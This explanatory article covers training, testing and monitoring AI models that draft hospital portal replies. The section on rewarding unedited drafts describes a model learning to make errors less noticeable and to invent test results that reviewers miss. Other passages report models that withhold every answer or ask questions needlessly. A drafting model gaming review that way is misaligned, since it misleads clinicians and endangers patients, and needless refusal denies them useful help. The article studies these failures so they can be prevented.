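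The best disclosure is probably one line, such as "Drafted with AI and reviewed by Maria Lopez, RN." It has to be as accurate as the rest of the reply. If Maria Lopez only glanced at the draft, "reviewed" is misleading, and if Dr Lee never saw it, Dr Lee's name doesn't belong in that line.

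## How to train a drafting model to handle uncertainty

Sent replies seem like ideal training data because each one is a message a clinician was willing to sign. Hospitals that use AI drafts collect them automatically, since the record system stores the patient's message, the draft and the reply. Chen and colleagues extracted 146,681 such sets from about three months of messages at Stanford in late 2024 and early 2025. A hospital could use sets like these to train a model to write the clinician's reply instead of the original draft.

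The new drafts would probably be shorter and sound more like the hospital's clinicians. But they might handle uncertainty no better, or even worse, because edits are a poor record of what was wrong with a draft.

### What edits leave out

A clinician may send a draft unedited without having checked it. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) followed 27 physicians at UW Health in Wisconsin who received GPT-4 drafts in 2023. The physicians used 1,327 drafts and sent about 15% of those unchanged or nearly so. Comparing the draft with the sent message can't show whether the physician opened the chart before sending it.

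Some reviewers also edit far more than others. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2026 pilot of AI-drafted visit notes, each physician's average share of changed words ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty explains some of that range, but the same draft could still be scored as nearly perfect or very poor depending on who edited it.

Training a model on anchored edits reinforces its own errors. If GPT-4o were trained on the reply in which the eye surgeon left "1 week" unchanged, it would learn that a surgeon recommends one week, and its later drafts would repeat the figure with more apparent support.

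Clinicians can also make more edits for style than for safety. The surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' study deleted redundant details 63 times and corrected wrong or ambiguous content 27 times, counting both editing methods tested. A model trained on those edits would mostly learn to write shorter messages.

What clinicians edit depends on the type of text. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that in visit notes, edits to orders (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%) were much more common than edits to language style (7.2%). *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system* describes a service where staff mostly adjusted the wording of routine reminders, but when a message concerned an abnormal value, they added facts about the patient and sometimes made the advice more urgent. A hospital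 that trains a model on all its messages together will therefore get a lot of data about tone from the routine ones.

Discarded drafts leave no correction. The Wisconsin physicians didn't use 82.5% of their drafts. A physician may have rejected a draft because it was dangerous or because typing two lines was quicker, and the data look the same either way. Nearly half of the drafts they did use differed so much from the sent reply that it would be hard to match each change to a fault.

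### Edits that teach a model to invent facts

A clinician's edit can be correct and still harmful as training data. Suppose a doctor opens the chart and adds "Your kidney test last week was normal" to a draft. If the model's prompt didn't include that test, training on the edited reply with that prompt teaches the model to make up kidney results.

This kind of edit seems to be common. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 visits for which software had drafted the notes, and estimates that over 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's input didn't support. The estimate is rough because it relies on a language model's flags and one researcher's check of 20 notes.

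They then tested how training on such edits affects a model. Real edited notes are confidential, so they used GPT-5.5 to simulate edits to AI-drafted hospital discharge summaries, based on summaries that clinicians had written for the same patients. When they fine-tuned three small open models on all the edits, their summaries covered more of what clinicians had included but also contained more unsupported statements. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

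The remedy was to have GPT-5.5 label each edit and undo the unsupported ones before training. This kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In 80% of cases, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on the filtered edits did at least as well as the original in 90% of cases.

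For one of the models, the filter's labels matched clinicians' judgments of what the record supported only about 78% of the time. Several of the researchers work at Abridge, which sells note-writing software. But the basic problem doesn't depend on their numbers, and it probably affects portal replies at least as much, because the prompts often omit test results.

Besides deleting the unsupported edits, a hospital could use them to find out what information the model lacks. If doctors keep adding kidney results to replies about painkillers, the model needs those results to draft the replies. The hospital can add the results to the prompt, or train the model to say in a reviewer note that they are missing.

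### Why "sent without edits" is a bad reward

Instead of imitating replies, a hospital could reward the model each time a reviewer sends a draft unedited. This looks like a direct measure of quality. But if *p* is the chance that a draft contains a serious error and *m* is the chance that the reviewer misses it, as in the test for withholding a draft, the average reward is

$$1 - p(1 - m)$$

This ignores edits for style. The model can increase its reward by making fewer errors, which lowers *p*, or by making errors that are harder to notice, which raises *m*.

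For example, suppose 100 patients on lisinopril ask about ibuprofen, and the model tells all of them that their kidney function is normal. This is wrong for 30 of them, and reviewers miss 15 of those errors, so 85 drafts go out unedited. If the model phrases the sentence more convincingly and reviewers miss 20 of the 30 errors, 90 drafts go out unedited. The reward goes up although the drafts contain just as many errors.

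Suppose the model instead asks each patient about her dose and puts the date of her kidney test in a reviewer note. All 100 drafts are appropriate, but reviewers reword 25 because the questions are clumsy. Only 75 go out unedited, so training would favour the invented result. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces drafts that go out unedited.

### The Dartmouth study

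The largest published test of training methods for portal drafts is *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026). The Dartmouth researchers collected 146,000 conversations from primary care at a rural US health system between 2020 and 2024. Each consisted of a patient's message, the clinician's reply and a summary of the patient's chart. They used 144,000 for training and drew test cases from the rest.

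With help from doctors and nurses, they sorted the content of replies into eight themes: empathy, questions about symptoms, questions about medication, medical assessment, medical planning, logistics, care coordination and contingency planning (what to do if things get worse).

Their main measure estimates how much a clinician would have to edit. A language model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. Sentences without a match are expected additions, and whatever remains in the draft is an expected deletion. Then

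$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{matches} + \text{deletions}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{matches} + \text{additions}}$$

Suppose a clinician would have written five sentences, and two of them match sentences in a ten-sentence draft. Precision is 2/10 and recall is 2/5. The study's "edit-F1" score is the harmonic mean of the two, which here is 0.27.

The researchers tested three small models that a hospital can run itself (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Aloe 8B, a medical version of Llama) with five methods. They also tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS, but only with prompts and only on invented messages based on real ones, because of patient privacy.

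The table gives averages for the three small models. The scores come from 300 real messages that nurses answered without a time limit. The last column covers all three of the study's test sets, in which 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 | Drafts that ask about symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 2% |
| Prompt that describes the eight themes | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 26% |
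| Prompt with five similar past conversations | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 1% |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 29% |

Fine-tuning on real replies doubled precision but cut recall by more than a third. The models learned to leave out the explanations and treatment plans that clinicians rarely write, so reviewers would have less to delete. But the drafts also left out more of what the nurses wanted to tell or ask the patient.

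This raises the edit-F1 score because the score counts additions and deletions equally. But a missing question is harder to notice than a redundant sentence, so a draft that needs fewer edits can be more dangerous.

### Why the fine-tuned models rarely asked questions

Fine-tuned models rarely ask questions because the clinicians they imitate rarely do. In a sample of replies clinicians had sent, 5% asked about symptoms and 2% about medication. When nurses had time to write an ideal reply to similar messages, those shares were 23% and 9%. Part of the gap may come from the survey form, which gave the nurses a separate box for each theme, but clinicians evidently ask less when they are busy.

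Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives an example of a draft that missed an important question. A 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

An older experiment also suggests that real replies are a poor standard. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* describes models fine-tuned on portal replies. According to Hu and colleagues, one of them trained on about 500,000 message–reply pairs, and four physicians rated its answers to ten messages significantly below those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The physicians also rated the real clinicians' replies below those of both GPT models. But the fine-tuned models did sometimes answer with a series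 of questions, so what a model learns depends on how the hospital's clinicians write.

The Dartmouth data probably also trained the models to make up some information. The chart summaries listed problems, recent visits and medications but no test results, yet the paper's example of a medical assessment is "Your iron levels look normal." The study didn't measure how often its models made up results like this.

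### Preference training and its limits

To get the model to ask more questions, the Dartmouth researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same message. Training makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the model's starting point. The fine-tuned model wrote 8,000 replies, 1,000 for each theme. A second model rewrote each reply twice, once with more of its theme and once with less. In the most effective set of pairs, the version with more of the theme was always preferred.

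This worked well on the invented messages, where most of the clinicians' replies contained questions. The score for including symptom questions when the clinician did rose from 0.17 with the basic prompt to 0.79, and for medication questions it rose from 0.08 to 0.49. Some commercial models did almost as well with a prompt describing the themes. For example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 for symptom questions and 0.39 for medication questions, so a hospital that can't train a model could still get much of the benefit.

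However, the preference-trained models scored only 0.18 for symptom questions on replies that clinicians had actually sent. Few of those replies contained any symptom questions, so the score is partly an unfair measure. It also reflects how the researchers made the preference pairs. If the preferred version always has more questions, the model learns to ask more often but learns little about when a question is necessary.

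### How much clinicians differ

By edit-F1, the best models' drafts need about as much editing as a colleague's reply would, even though their scores look very low. A physician and two nurses each answered the same 40 messages, and when the researchers treated one person's reply as a draft for another, the average edit-F1 was 0.24. On the same kind of message, the best commercial result was 0.26, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the theme prompt, and the best preference-trained model scored 0.25.

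That may not be good enough to save time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts would substantially help physicians only if they had to edit less than 30% of each one.

The study concludes that hospitals should adapt models to individual clinicians. This makes sense for tone and length, and perhaps for contingency plans, which some clinicians think burden patients more than they help. It makes less sense for safety, because whether a patient is asked about her kidneys shouldn't depend on which doctor opens her message. A model adapted to a doctor who never asks would leave the question out of its drafts, removing the one thing that might have reminded the doctor to ask.

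### What prompt changes achieved in live pilots

Most hospitals can't retrain the model behind Epic's tool, but they can change its prompt. In the Wisconsin pilot, the team had ChatGPT paraphrase an expert's prompt 20 times and kept the five versions whose wording was most predictable to a language model. They added example replies, then chose the version whose output came closest to a set of reference answers.

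After the prompt change, physicians gave a thumbs-down to 8.2% of drafts instead of 12.0%. But they used only 14.7% of drafts, down from 20.0%. Afshar and colleagues suggest that physicians had already formed an opinion of the drafts and didn't revise it. Physicians may also have complained less because they were reading fewer drafts. Use later reached 35.8%, but only after 17 nurses joined and staff received more training, so we can't attribute the increase to the prompt.

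The five published candidates for the new prompt instruct the model to write a helpful, honest and positive reply, but none mentions missing information. Even a completely successful version might have done little to improve how the model handles uncertainty.

Other hospitals had better results when they changed the content of the prompt. In a pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians accepted significantly more drafts after several rounds of prompt revision and rated 74% of them helpful. In Colorado, adding the assessment and plan from the patient's last visit to the prompt made some replies useful. This change comes closer to addressing uncertainty because it gives the model facts about the patient.

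Instructions can also conflict. For a University of Pennsylvania survey reported in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up questions when it lacked information and to keep replies preferably under 150 characters. The ibuprofen question needs more characters than that. Clinicians rated the replies about as accurate as real doctors' replies, but the survey didn't measure whether the model asked the right questions.

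### A penalty that makes honesty the best policy

Training can target doubt directly if the model states a confidence for each claim and someone can later check the claim. Suppose the model states confidence *x*, and the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome: (1 − *x*)² if the claim is right and *x*² if it is wrong. This is called the Brier score. If the true chance of being right is *a*, the expected penalty is

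$$a(1-x)^2 + (1-a)x^2 = (x-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The last term doesn't depend on *x*, and the squared term is smallest when *x* equals *a*, so the best confidence to report is the true probability. For a claim with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model reports 70% and 0.27 if it reports 95%.

Squaring the distance from the outcome matters. If the penalty were the distance itself, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so training would encourage overconfidence.

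The Brier score alone has a loophole. A model could write something obviously false, report 0% confidence and receive no penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) cites work by Damani and colleagues (2025) that avoids this by also rewarding correct answers, and argues that this reward must have more weight than the penalty. A short calculation shows why. If a right answer earns *w*, an honest attempt is worth

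$$wa - a(1-a) = a(w - 1 + a)$$

The deliberate falsehood scores 0. With *w* at 0.5, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.06 on average, so the falsehood scores higher. If *w* is greater than 1, an honest attempt with any chance of being right always scores higher on average than the falsehood.

### Rewards for withholding

Another approach lets the model decline to answer. It scores +1 for a right answer, 0 for withholding and −*c* for a wrong answer. Answering has an expected score of *a* − *c*(1 − *a*), which is above 0 only when

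$$a > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* at 4, the model should answer only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. With *c* at 1, the threshold is 50%. With *c* at 0, any guess that might be right is better than withholding an answer, which is why ordinary training that rewards only right answers encourages guessing.

A hospital could set *c* higher for messages about warfarin than for messages about parking. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level *t* between 0 and 1, and the reward for withholding an answer becomes 2*t* − 1. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong answer scores −1, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*.

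These rewards reduce wrong answers. *TIAR* cites a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues in which three-way rewards reduced hallucination by 19.1%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the idea on medical exam questions with two small models. When "I don't know" earned a reward of 0.3, Qwen3 4B chose it 41.0% of the time, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

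After training, Qwen got 48.7% of all questions right, down from as much as 67.5% before. On these numbers, a little over half of the withheld answers would have been wrong, and most of the rest would have been right. This could be a good tradeoff for a drug dose, but for routine questions reviewers would lose many useful drafts.

The other model, Granite 3.3 2B, withheld every answer at the same reward. *KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen even when withholding earns nothing. During training, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose it gets a hard question wrong six times and withholds twice. If a wrong answer scores −1 and withholding scores 0, the average is −0.75, so training reinforces withholding. Early in training, many groups contain no right answer that would score higher. Once the model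 withholds every time, all its attempts score the same, so training no longer moves it back towards answering.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this by setting the reward separately for each question. Before training, the researchers estimate the model's chance of answering the question correctly. Refusing to answer earns a reward of 1 minus that chance, reduced if the model starts refusing too much. A model that usually gets a question right therefore gains little by refusing it.

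For portal drafts, it is probably better to train the model to report its confidence and let separate software decide whether to withhold the draft. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* favours a similar fix. The hospital could then raise the confidence threshold for warfarin without retraining the model, and reviewers could see why the system had withheld a draft.

Both kinds of reward need a known right answer, which exam questions have but most portal messages don't. A patient's record can show whether a kidney test was normal, so training could start with claims of that kind, but it can't show whether three days of ibuprofen is too many. Drafting is also open-ended, and the exam study's method failed on open-ended questions because the model generated "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

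### Paired records that differ in one fact

To answer the ibuprofen question, the model needs to learn which missing facts should change its reply. A hospital could teach this with pairs of records that differ in only one fact. This is a proposal, and none of the studies above tested it on portal drafts.

Suppose a patient on lisinopril writes that her knee hurts, that she plans to take 200 mg of ibuprofen twice a day for three days, and that she is eating and drinking normally. Clinicians would write the right output for the original and for each variation:

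| Version | Draft | Reviewer note |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a normal kidney test two months ago | Answers her question, with a blank for the number of days | Gives the result and its date |
| The kidney test is 14 months old | Asks her to hold off for now | Asks the reviewer to order a test or accept the old result |
| Her message doesn't mention a dose | Asks how much she plans to take | Gives the result and its date |
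| She uses a different pharmacy | Same as the original | Same as the original |

The pharmacy version teaches the model to ignore irrelevant changes. Without such examples, the model might learn to be cautious whenever anything in a record looks unusual.

Pairs solve a problem that the Dartmouth preference training did not. When the record has a recent kidney test, the preferred reply answers and the rejected reply says to hold off. When the test is old, the preference is reversed. A model that always answers, or always says to hold off, gets half of these comparisons wrong. The model can get both right only by using the date of the test.

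The pairs also avoid the main faults of edit data. Clinicians decide in advance what each record requires, so the target doesn't depend on whether a busy reviewer noticed a problem. Researchers in the Dartmouth study asked clinicians in interviews how a reply would change if one detail of the message changed. A hospital would need to ask nearly the same question.

The cost seems manageable. Dartmouth paid clinicians $50 to write ten replies, about an hour's work. At that rate, 1,000 pairs of replies would cost $10,000 and take 200 hours, and having a second clinician check them would add to both. Developers could decide which facts to vary first by looking at which chart facts doctors repeatedly use to correct replies.

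The training pairs should cover many drugs, tests and time limits. If every old test in them is a kidney test, the model may learn a rule about kidneys and ignore an old potassium result. Deleting a result can leave clues elsewhere in the record, such as a visit note that mentions "stage 3 kidney disease", so someone has to check for them. Clinicians will disagree about some pairs. The hospital can settle a disagreement with a policy, such as its 12-month limit on kidney tests, or leave the pair out, but it shouldn't train the model on one doctor's preference as though it were a fact.

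A hospital that can't train its model could put two or three pairs in the prompt as examples, as the Wisconsin team did with ordinary replies. It should keep those pairs out of any later test, including those with planted errors, because a model can do well on a case it has already seen without learning to notice missing facts.

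## How to test the drafts and the review before and after release

A hospital has to test both the drafts and the replies sent after review. It needs the results to estimate *p*, the chance of a serious error in a draft, and *m*, the share of those errors that reviewers miss, and it uses both to decide when to withhold a draft. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers send every draft they find no fault with, patients receive 4 dangerous replies per 1,000 drafts when reviewers miss 20% of the errors, and 14 when they miss 70%.

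### Stanford's error checker

The most detailed published method for finding errors in drafts is the checker that Chen and colleagues built at Stanford in 2025. It sorts errors into 59 codes across five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigmatisation, and accessibility. The codes range from a wrong name in the greeting to a missed escalation of care. Physicians and researchers wrote the first 37 codes. OpenAI's o3-mini then labelled 1,000 drafts and proposed 13 more, and a physician reorganised the list and extended it by hand.

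A language model checks each draft against the patient's message and the chart data available when the draft was written. If the model finds an error, it picks the codes that apply and gives a reason for each. An enhanced version also retrieves up to five similar past messages, with the replies clinicians sent, to show the model how the clinic usually handles such questions.

Chen and colleagues ran both versions on 1,570 messages. The basic version flagged 350 drafts and the enhanced one 307. A physician then labelled 100 of the drafts, and the team treated those labels as correct.

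| Measured on individual error codes | Basic version | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of the physician's labels that the checker found | 30 of 102 (29%) | 59 of 102 (58%) |
| Precision: share of the checker's labels that the physician agreed with | 30 of 132 (23%) | 59 of 134 (44%) |
| Drafts on which all the labels matched | 33% | 50% |

Using past replies roughly doubled both sensitivity and precision, but the version that used them still missed 42% of the errors, and more than half of its labels were wrong. It often missed breaches of local workflow, probably because clinics rarely write those rules down, and it often called clear instructions ambiguous. Some of these mistakes may be differences of opinion, since a second physician would probably have labelled some drafts differently.

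The physician found errors in 57 of the 100 drafts, but this doesn't give the error rate for all of Stanford's drafts because the team chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged drafts, whereas the checker flagged only about a fifth of all drafts. If, for example, 40 of the 50 flagged drafts and 17 of the 50 unflagged ones had errors, the error rate across all drafts would be about 43% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 34%). The real split could give a quite different figure.

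The same sampling overstates the checker's sensitivity, because the errors it misses are mostly in unflagged drafts, which are underrepresented in the sample. In this example, the checker flags 40 of the 57 faulty drafts in the sample (70%) but only 37% of the faulty drafts in ordinary traffic.

A checker this accurate can help choose which drafts a physician should read. It can also compare two prompts on thousands of drafts, if a person checks a sample of each prompt's drafts. It can't show that an unflagged draft is safe, and its count of flags isn't an error rate. It isn't accurate enough to warn reviewers about individual drafts, since most of its warnings would be wrong.

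AI checkers have particular trouble catching omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of visit notes in which one note had a known error and the other didn't. Eight versions of an AI judge gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when something had been removed (chance would give 50%).

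Detection improved when the software first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Two such methods caught 25% and 37% of omissions and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of correct notes. The researchers work at Composo, which runs AI judges commercially, so they had little incentive to understate the judges' performance.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar weakness in AI reviews of psychology papers. The best system caught 71 of 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. A hospital should therefore pair a general checker with a list of facts that the draft ought to mention or ask about.

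### A test set for doubt

A hospital can test how a model handles missing facts by giving it paired cases like the ones proposed for training, but with different drugs and medical tests. This is faster than using ordinary messages, because nobody knows in advance which facts those messages are missing.

For example, a patient who takes a potassium supplement with a diuretic asks whether to continue the supplement. Her record has a normal potassium result from two weeks ago and a note that she should continue.

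| Change to the case | Correct output |
|---|---|
| None | A direct answer, with no hedge and no question |
| Delete the potassium result | No advice that assumes a normal result, and a reviewer note that the record has none |
| Date the result 14 months ago | The same, with the date in the note |
| Add a second note from the same day that tells her to stop | A reviewer note quoting both, and a blank for the decision |
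| Have her mention that she sometimes takes extra tablets | A question about how many |
| Move the plan to a scanned letter that the system can't read | A withheld draft, with the reason |
| Delete an old cholesterol result | The same as with no change |

Another kind of case tests whether the model preserves a doctor's doubt. For example, a scan report mentions "possible pneumonia", and the patient asks, "So do I have pneumonia?" *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a study of AI summaries, offers a simple way to score the answer. The finding is "hardened" if the text presents it as confirmed, "carried" if it remains possible, and "dropped" if it disappears. The study paired each altered record with a control that was only reworded, to rule out wording alone as the cause of the result.

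The unchanged cases matter as much as the altered ones. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), Yang and Wu tested three models on 50 invented patient cases at four levels of completeness. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or refer the case to a clinician. Given all the evidence in a case, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more 50% of the time, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The models weren't told that the evidence was complete, so some of those requests may have been reasonable. But a test with only incomplete cases would have made Qwen look careful, without showing how often it asks for more when it already has all the evidence.

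Some missing facts make no difference to a decision. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise this, using clinical scoring systems, which add up points for a patient's risk factors. If a patient's score is already above the cut-off for treatment, a missing item that could only add points can't change the decision. Recent models could explain the scoring rules correctly, but they answered some cases when they shouldn't have and declined others they could have answered.

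It is hard to remove every trace of a fact from a visit note. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times, and 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test that automatically deleted the second half of the patient's last message. The researchers then had to check whether the question had become unanswerable, and whether it was a clinical question at all.

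It is better for clinicians to choose which clues to remove from a case. For *CLExEval* (2026), clinicians ranked the clues in 40 cases by importance and removed the strongest in stages, which gave five versions of each case.

Clinicians should also write the correct output for each case before anyone runs the model. An AI judge can do some of the scoring, but people should check its scores, because *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* found that how safe a model appeared depended on which judge was used.

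A draft should get credit for a question only if the question is about the missing fact. In *PSEBench* (2026), a test on reports of patient safety events, Llama 3.1 8B generated four or more questions in most cases with a missing fact but seldom identified the fact. The leading commercial models averaged about one question per case. The Dartmouth editing measure in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* can't replace this scoring because it counts a missing question as one more sentence to add.

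The hospital should report two failure rates: how often drafts omit a real doubt, and how often they express doubt when nothing relevant is missing. It can also test the model on pairs of cases, one that warrants doubt and one that doesn't, and give credit only if the model handles both correctly, so that a model that always hedges scores zero.

### Trials with planted errors

A hospital can measure what reviewers miss by putting known errors into test drafts and checking which ones remain when the reviewer presses send. In a study of this kind by Biro and colleagues (2025), cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and about the same share of the omissions.

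If that result is typical, reviewers miss around 70% of errors, and the 50% used in the earlier example of when to withhold a draft was optimistic. At 70%, the expected harm that the draft adds in that example would rise from 1.2 to 2 minutes of clinician time. The result is also some evidence against the idea that omissions are much harder to notice than false statements, although researchers may tend to plant fairly obvious omissions.

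People do much better when finding errors is their main task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which radiologists looked for planted errors in 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89%, and other attendings and residents caught 80%, though many of those errors, such as misspellings, were also easier to see. A trial should therefore ask reviewers to answer messages as they normally would, because telling them to look for errors would test how well they proofread.

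Suppose 30 reviewers each answer 40 messages, half with reviewer notes and half without, in random order. Four drafts in each half contain a planted error. Every message has a correct and a flawed version, and different reviewers see different versions, so that an unusually hard message doesn't distort the comparison. The errors should include:

- a statement that contradicts the chart
- a missing question
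- routine advice in reply to an urgent message
- a wrong medical fact
- a false claim about what the signer has done

The notes should come from the software that the hospital plans to use. Some planted errors will then have no note, and some correct drafts will have a mistaken one, so the test will show whether the notes make reviewers less careful with unmarked text. Having the same reviewers answer another set of messages without drafts would show how often they make serious errors on their own.

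The main result should be whether the error is still in the sent reply, because a reviewer who is shown an error may not correct it. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI summaries, about half of them with software that flagged likely errors and omissions. With the software, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the software pointed out rose from 50% to 79%, with no change in review time. But the share the clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50% to 60%, which could be due to chance. An automated check also suggested that the final summaries improved by similar amounts with and without flags.

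The example trial would have 120 planted errors with notes and 120 without. If notes raised the catch rate from 30% to 50%, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 12 points either way, or somewhat more because each reviewer contributes several results. For one type of error, with 24 examples in each group, the margin would be about 27 points. The trial could show that notes help overall, but a hospital that wanted to know which types of error the notes help reviewers catch would need many more reviewers.

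In this trial, one draft in five has an error, a much higher rate of dangerous drafts than most reviewers would expect in practice. Reviewers may become suspicious and check more carefully than usual, so the measured catch rate is probably an upper limit. Spreading fewer errors over several weeks would be more realistic but would take more of the reviewers' time.

### A closed place to run the trial

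Trials that plant errors in drafts to test reviewers belong in a separate system. Running them in the live inbox would show how reviewers behave on an ordinary day, but if the software meant to intercept the messages failed once, a patient would receive advice that the hospital knew was wrong.

*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, 2026) describes a possible starting point, a web page inside Johns Hopkins University's firewall where staff can run AI on real portal messages without touching the live record. The team loaded 6,941 requests for medical advice from 497 accounts of older patients. GPT-4.1 drafted replies, sorted messages, flagged urgent ones and identified each message's likely author, in about five seconds and for an estimated 4.4 cents or less per message. Staff could compare a conversation with and without the AI's additions.

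The project tested whether the system worked but did not measure the drafts' accuracy. Clinicians who tried it asked for more information about each patient. A planted-error trial would also need to provide that information, because a reviewer can't check a kidney result without the patient's chart.

The software that removes personal details missed 4 of them in a test on 110 items, so the team continued to treat every message as confidential. It also sometimes removed drug names, which could leave the drafting model without a fact from the original message. A planted-error trial would avoid both problems by using invented patients with complete charts.

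The test system should have no connection to the portal, email or text messages, and its "send" button should only save the reply. Every screen should have a label showing that it is a test. The hospital should keep test replies out of real charts, training data and the archive of past replies that a checker searches, because a planted error could otherwise turn up later as an example of good practice. Reviewers should know that they are in a study and that some drafts may be wrong, but not which ones. Afterwards, the hospital should show them the errors they missed.

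### How many drafts to check

Suppose a physician checks 300 randomly chosen drafts against the chart and finds no serious error. That is reassuring, but the error rate could still be as high as 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 drafts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, zero errors in *n* drafts gives a 95% upper limit of about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the physician would have to check 3,000 drafts and find no errors. At two minutes each, that would take 100 hours.

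The difference between a serious error rate of 1% and one of 0.1% is large at a busy hospital. If every one of Emory's 268,087 requests for medical advice in December 2025 had received an AI draft, then before any review, a 1% rate would have meant about 2,700 drafts with a serious error and a 0.1% rate about 270.

The calculation assumes that the physician finds every serious error. If they find only half, the limit for 300 drafts doubles to 2%. The limit also applies only to the mix of messages in the sample. If the 300 drafts were spread evenly over Emory's 16 message categories, each category would have about 19, and if no errors were found in those 19, the error rate for that category could still be as high as 15%. A hospital should therefore take larger samples of the messages where a mistake could do the most harm, such as those about blood thinners.

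The Stanford checker can't replace this reading, because only a random sample of the unflagged drafts would show how many errors it had missed.

### What to monitor after release

A drafting system can get worse after it passes its tests. Vendors replace models, hospitals edit prompts, and reviewers get used to the drafts. The figures that are easiest to collect can all mislead:

| Measure | How it can mislead |
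|---|---|
| Share of drafts used | It rises if drafts improve, but also if reviewers are too busy to write their own replies. |
| Share sent unedited | An unedited draft may be excellent, or nobody may have checked it. |
| Time before sending | A long time may be an interruption, and the log may omit time spent in the chart. |
| Share of flags overruled | The flags may be wrong, or reviewers may have stopped reading them. |
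| Errors found by an AI checker | The count can change because someone updated the checker. |
| Incident reports | No reports may mean no errors, or that nobody noticed them. |

The Stanford data illustrate the problem with the first measure. Clinicians used 132 of the 1,570 drafts, and these were better by the checker's count, with 0.27 errors each compared with 0.69 in the rest. But subtle clinical errors, such as a missed escalation or a missing safety warning, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in used drafts than in unused ones. The used drafts contained only 36 errors in all, so one or two errors could account for each increase. Still, this is what one would expect if reviewers reject obvious errors and let subtle ones through.

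Measures of editing have the same weakness, and studies of AI-drafted replies have commonly relied on them, according to Guo and colleagues. Cao and colleagues also point out that a draft needing few edits may not save work, since someone still has to verify it.

An AI checker is useful for tracking trends only if its model and instructions stay the same. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an AI reviewer judged 1,295 possible errors in visit notes twice, with only its instructions changed. It confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. A hospital that replaces its checker should run the new one on several months of old drafts before comparing the new figures with earlier ones.

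Some measures are harder to misread. When reviewer notes flag old kidney tests for a decision, the hospital can count how often the reply went out without anyone ordering a new test or accepting the old result. A second clinician can also read a random sample of overruled flags and judge whether the reviewer was right.

The best single measure is probably a monthly audit in which a clinician checks a random sample of sent replies against the chart. The sample should include replies that staff wrote without an AI draft, because the error rate for drafted replies means little without the rate for unaided ones. The auditor shouldn't know which replies began as AI drafts.

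### Who should see the results and when to stop

Signers should see their own department's results, including the kinds of errors reviewers miss, because they are responsible for the replies. Individual scores should go only to the reviewer concerned, at least at first, because people will report fewer errors if managers use the scores for discipline. Whoever maintains the prompts needs the actual faulty drafts, and the vendor should get them too, with patients' details removed.

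One named clinician should have the authority to switch off drafting without approval from the people who bought the system. Before release, the hospital should also agree on the reasons for switching it off, because a committee that has just spent a year introducing a tool may find it easy to explain away a bad month.

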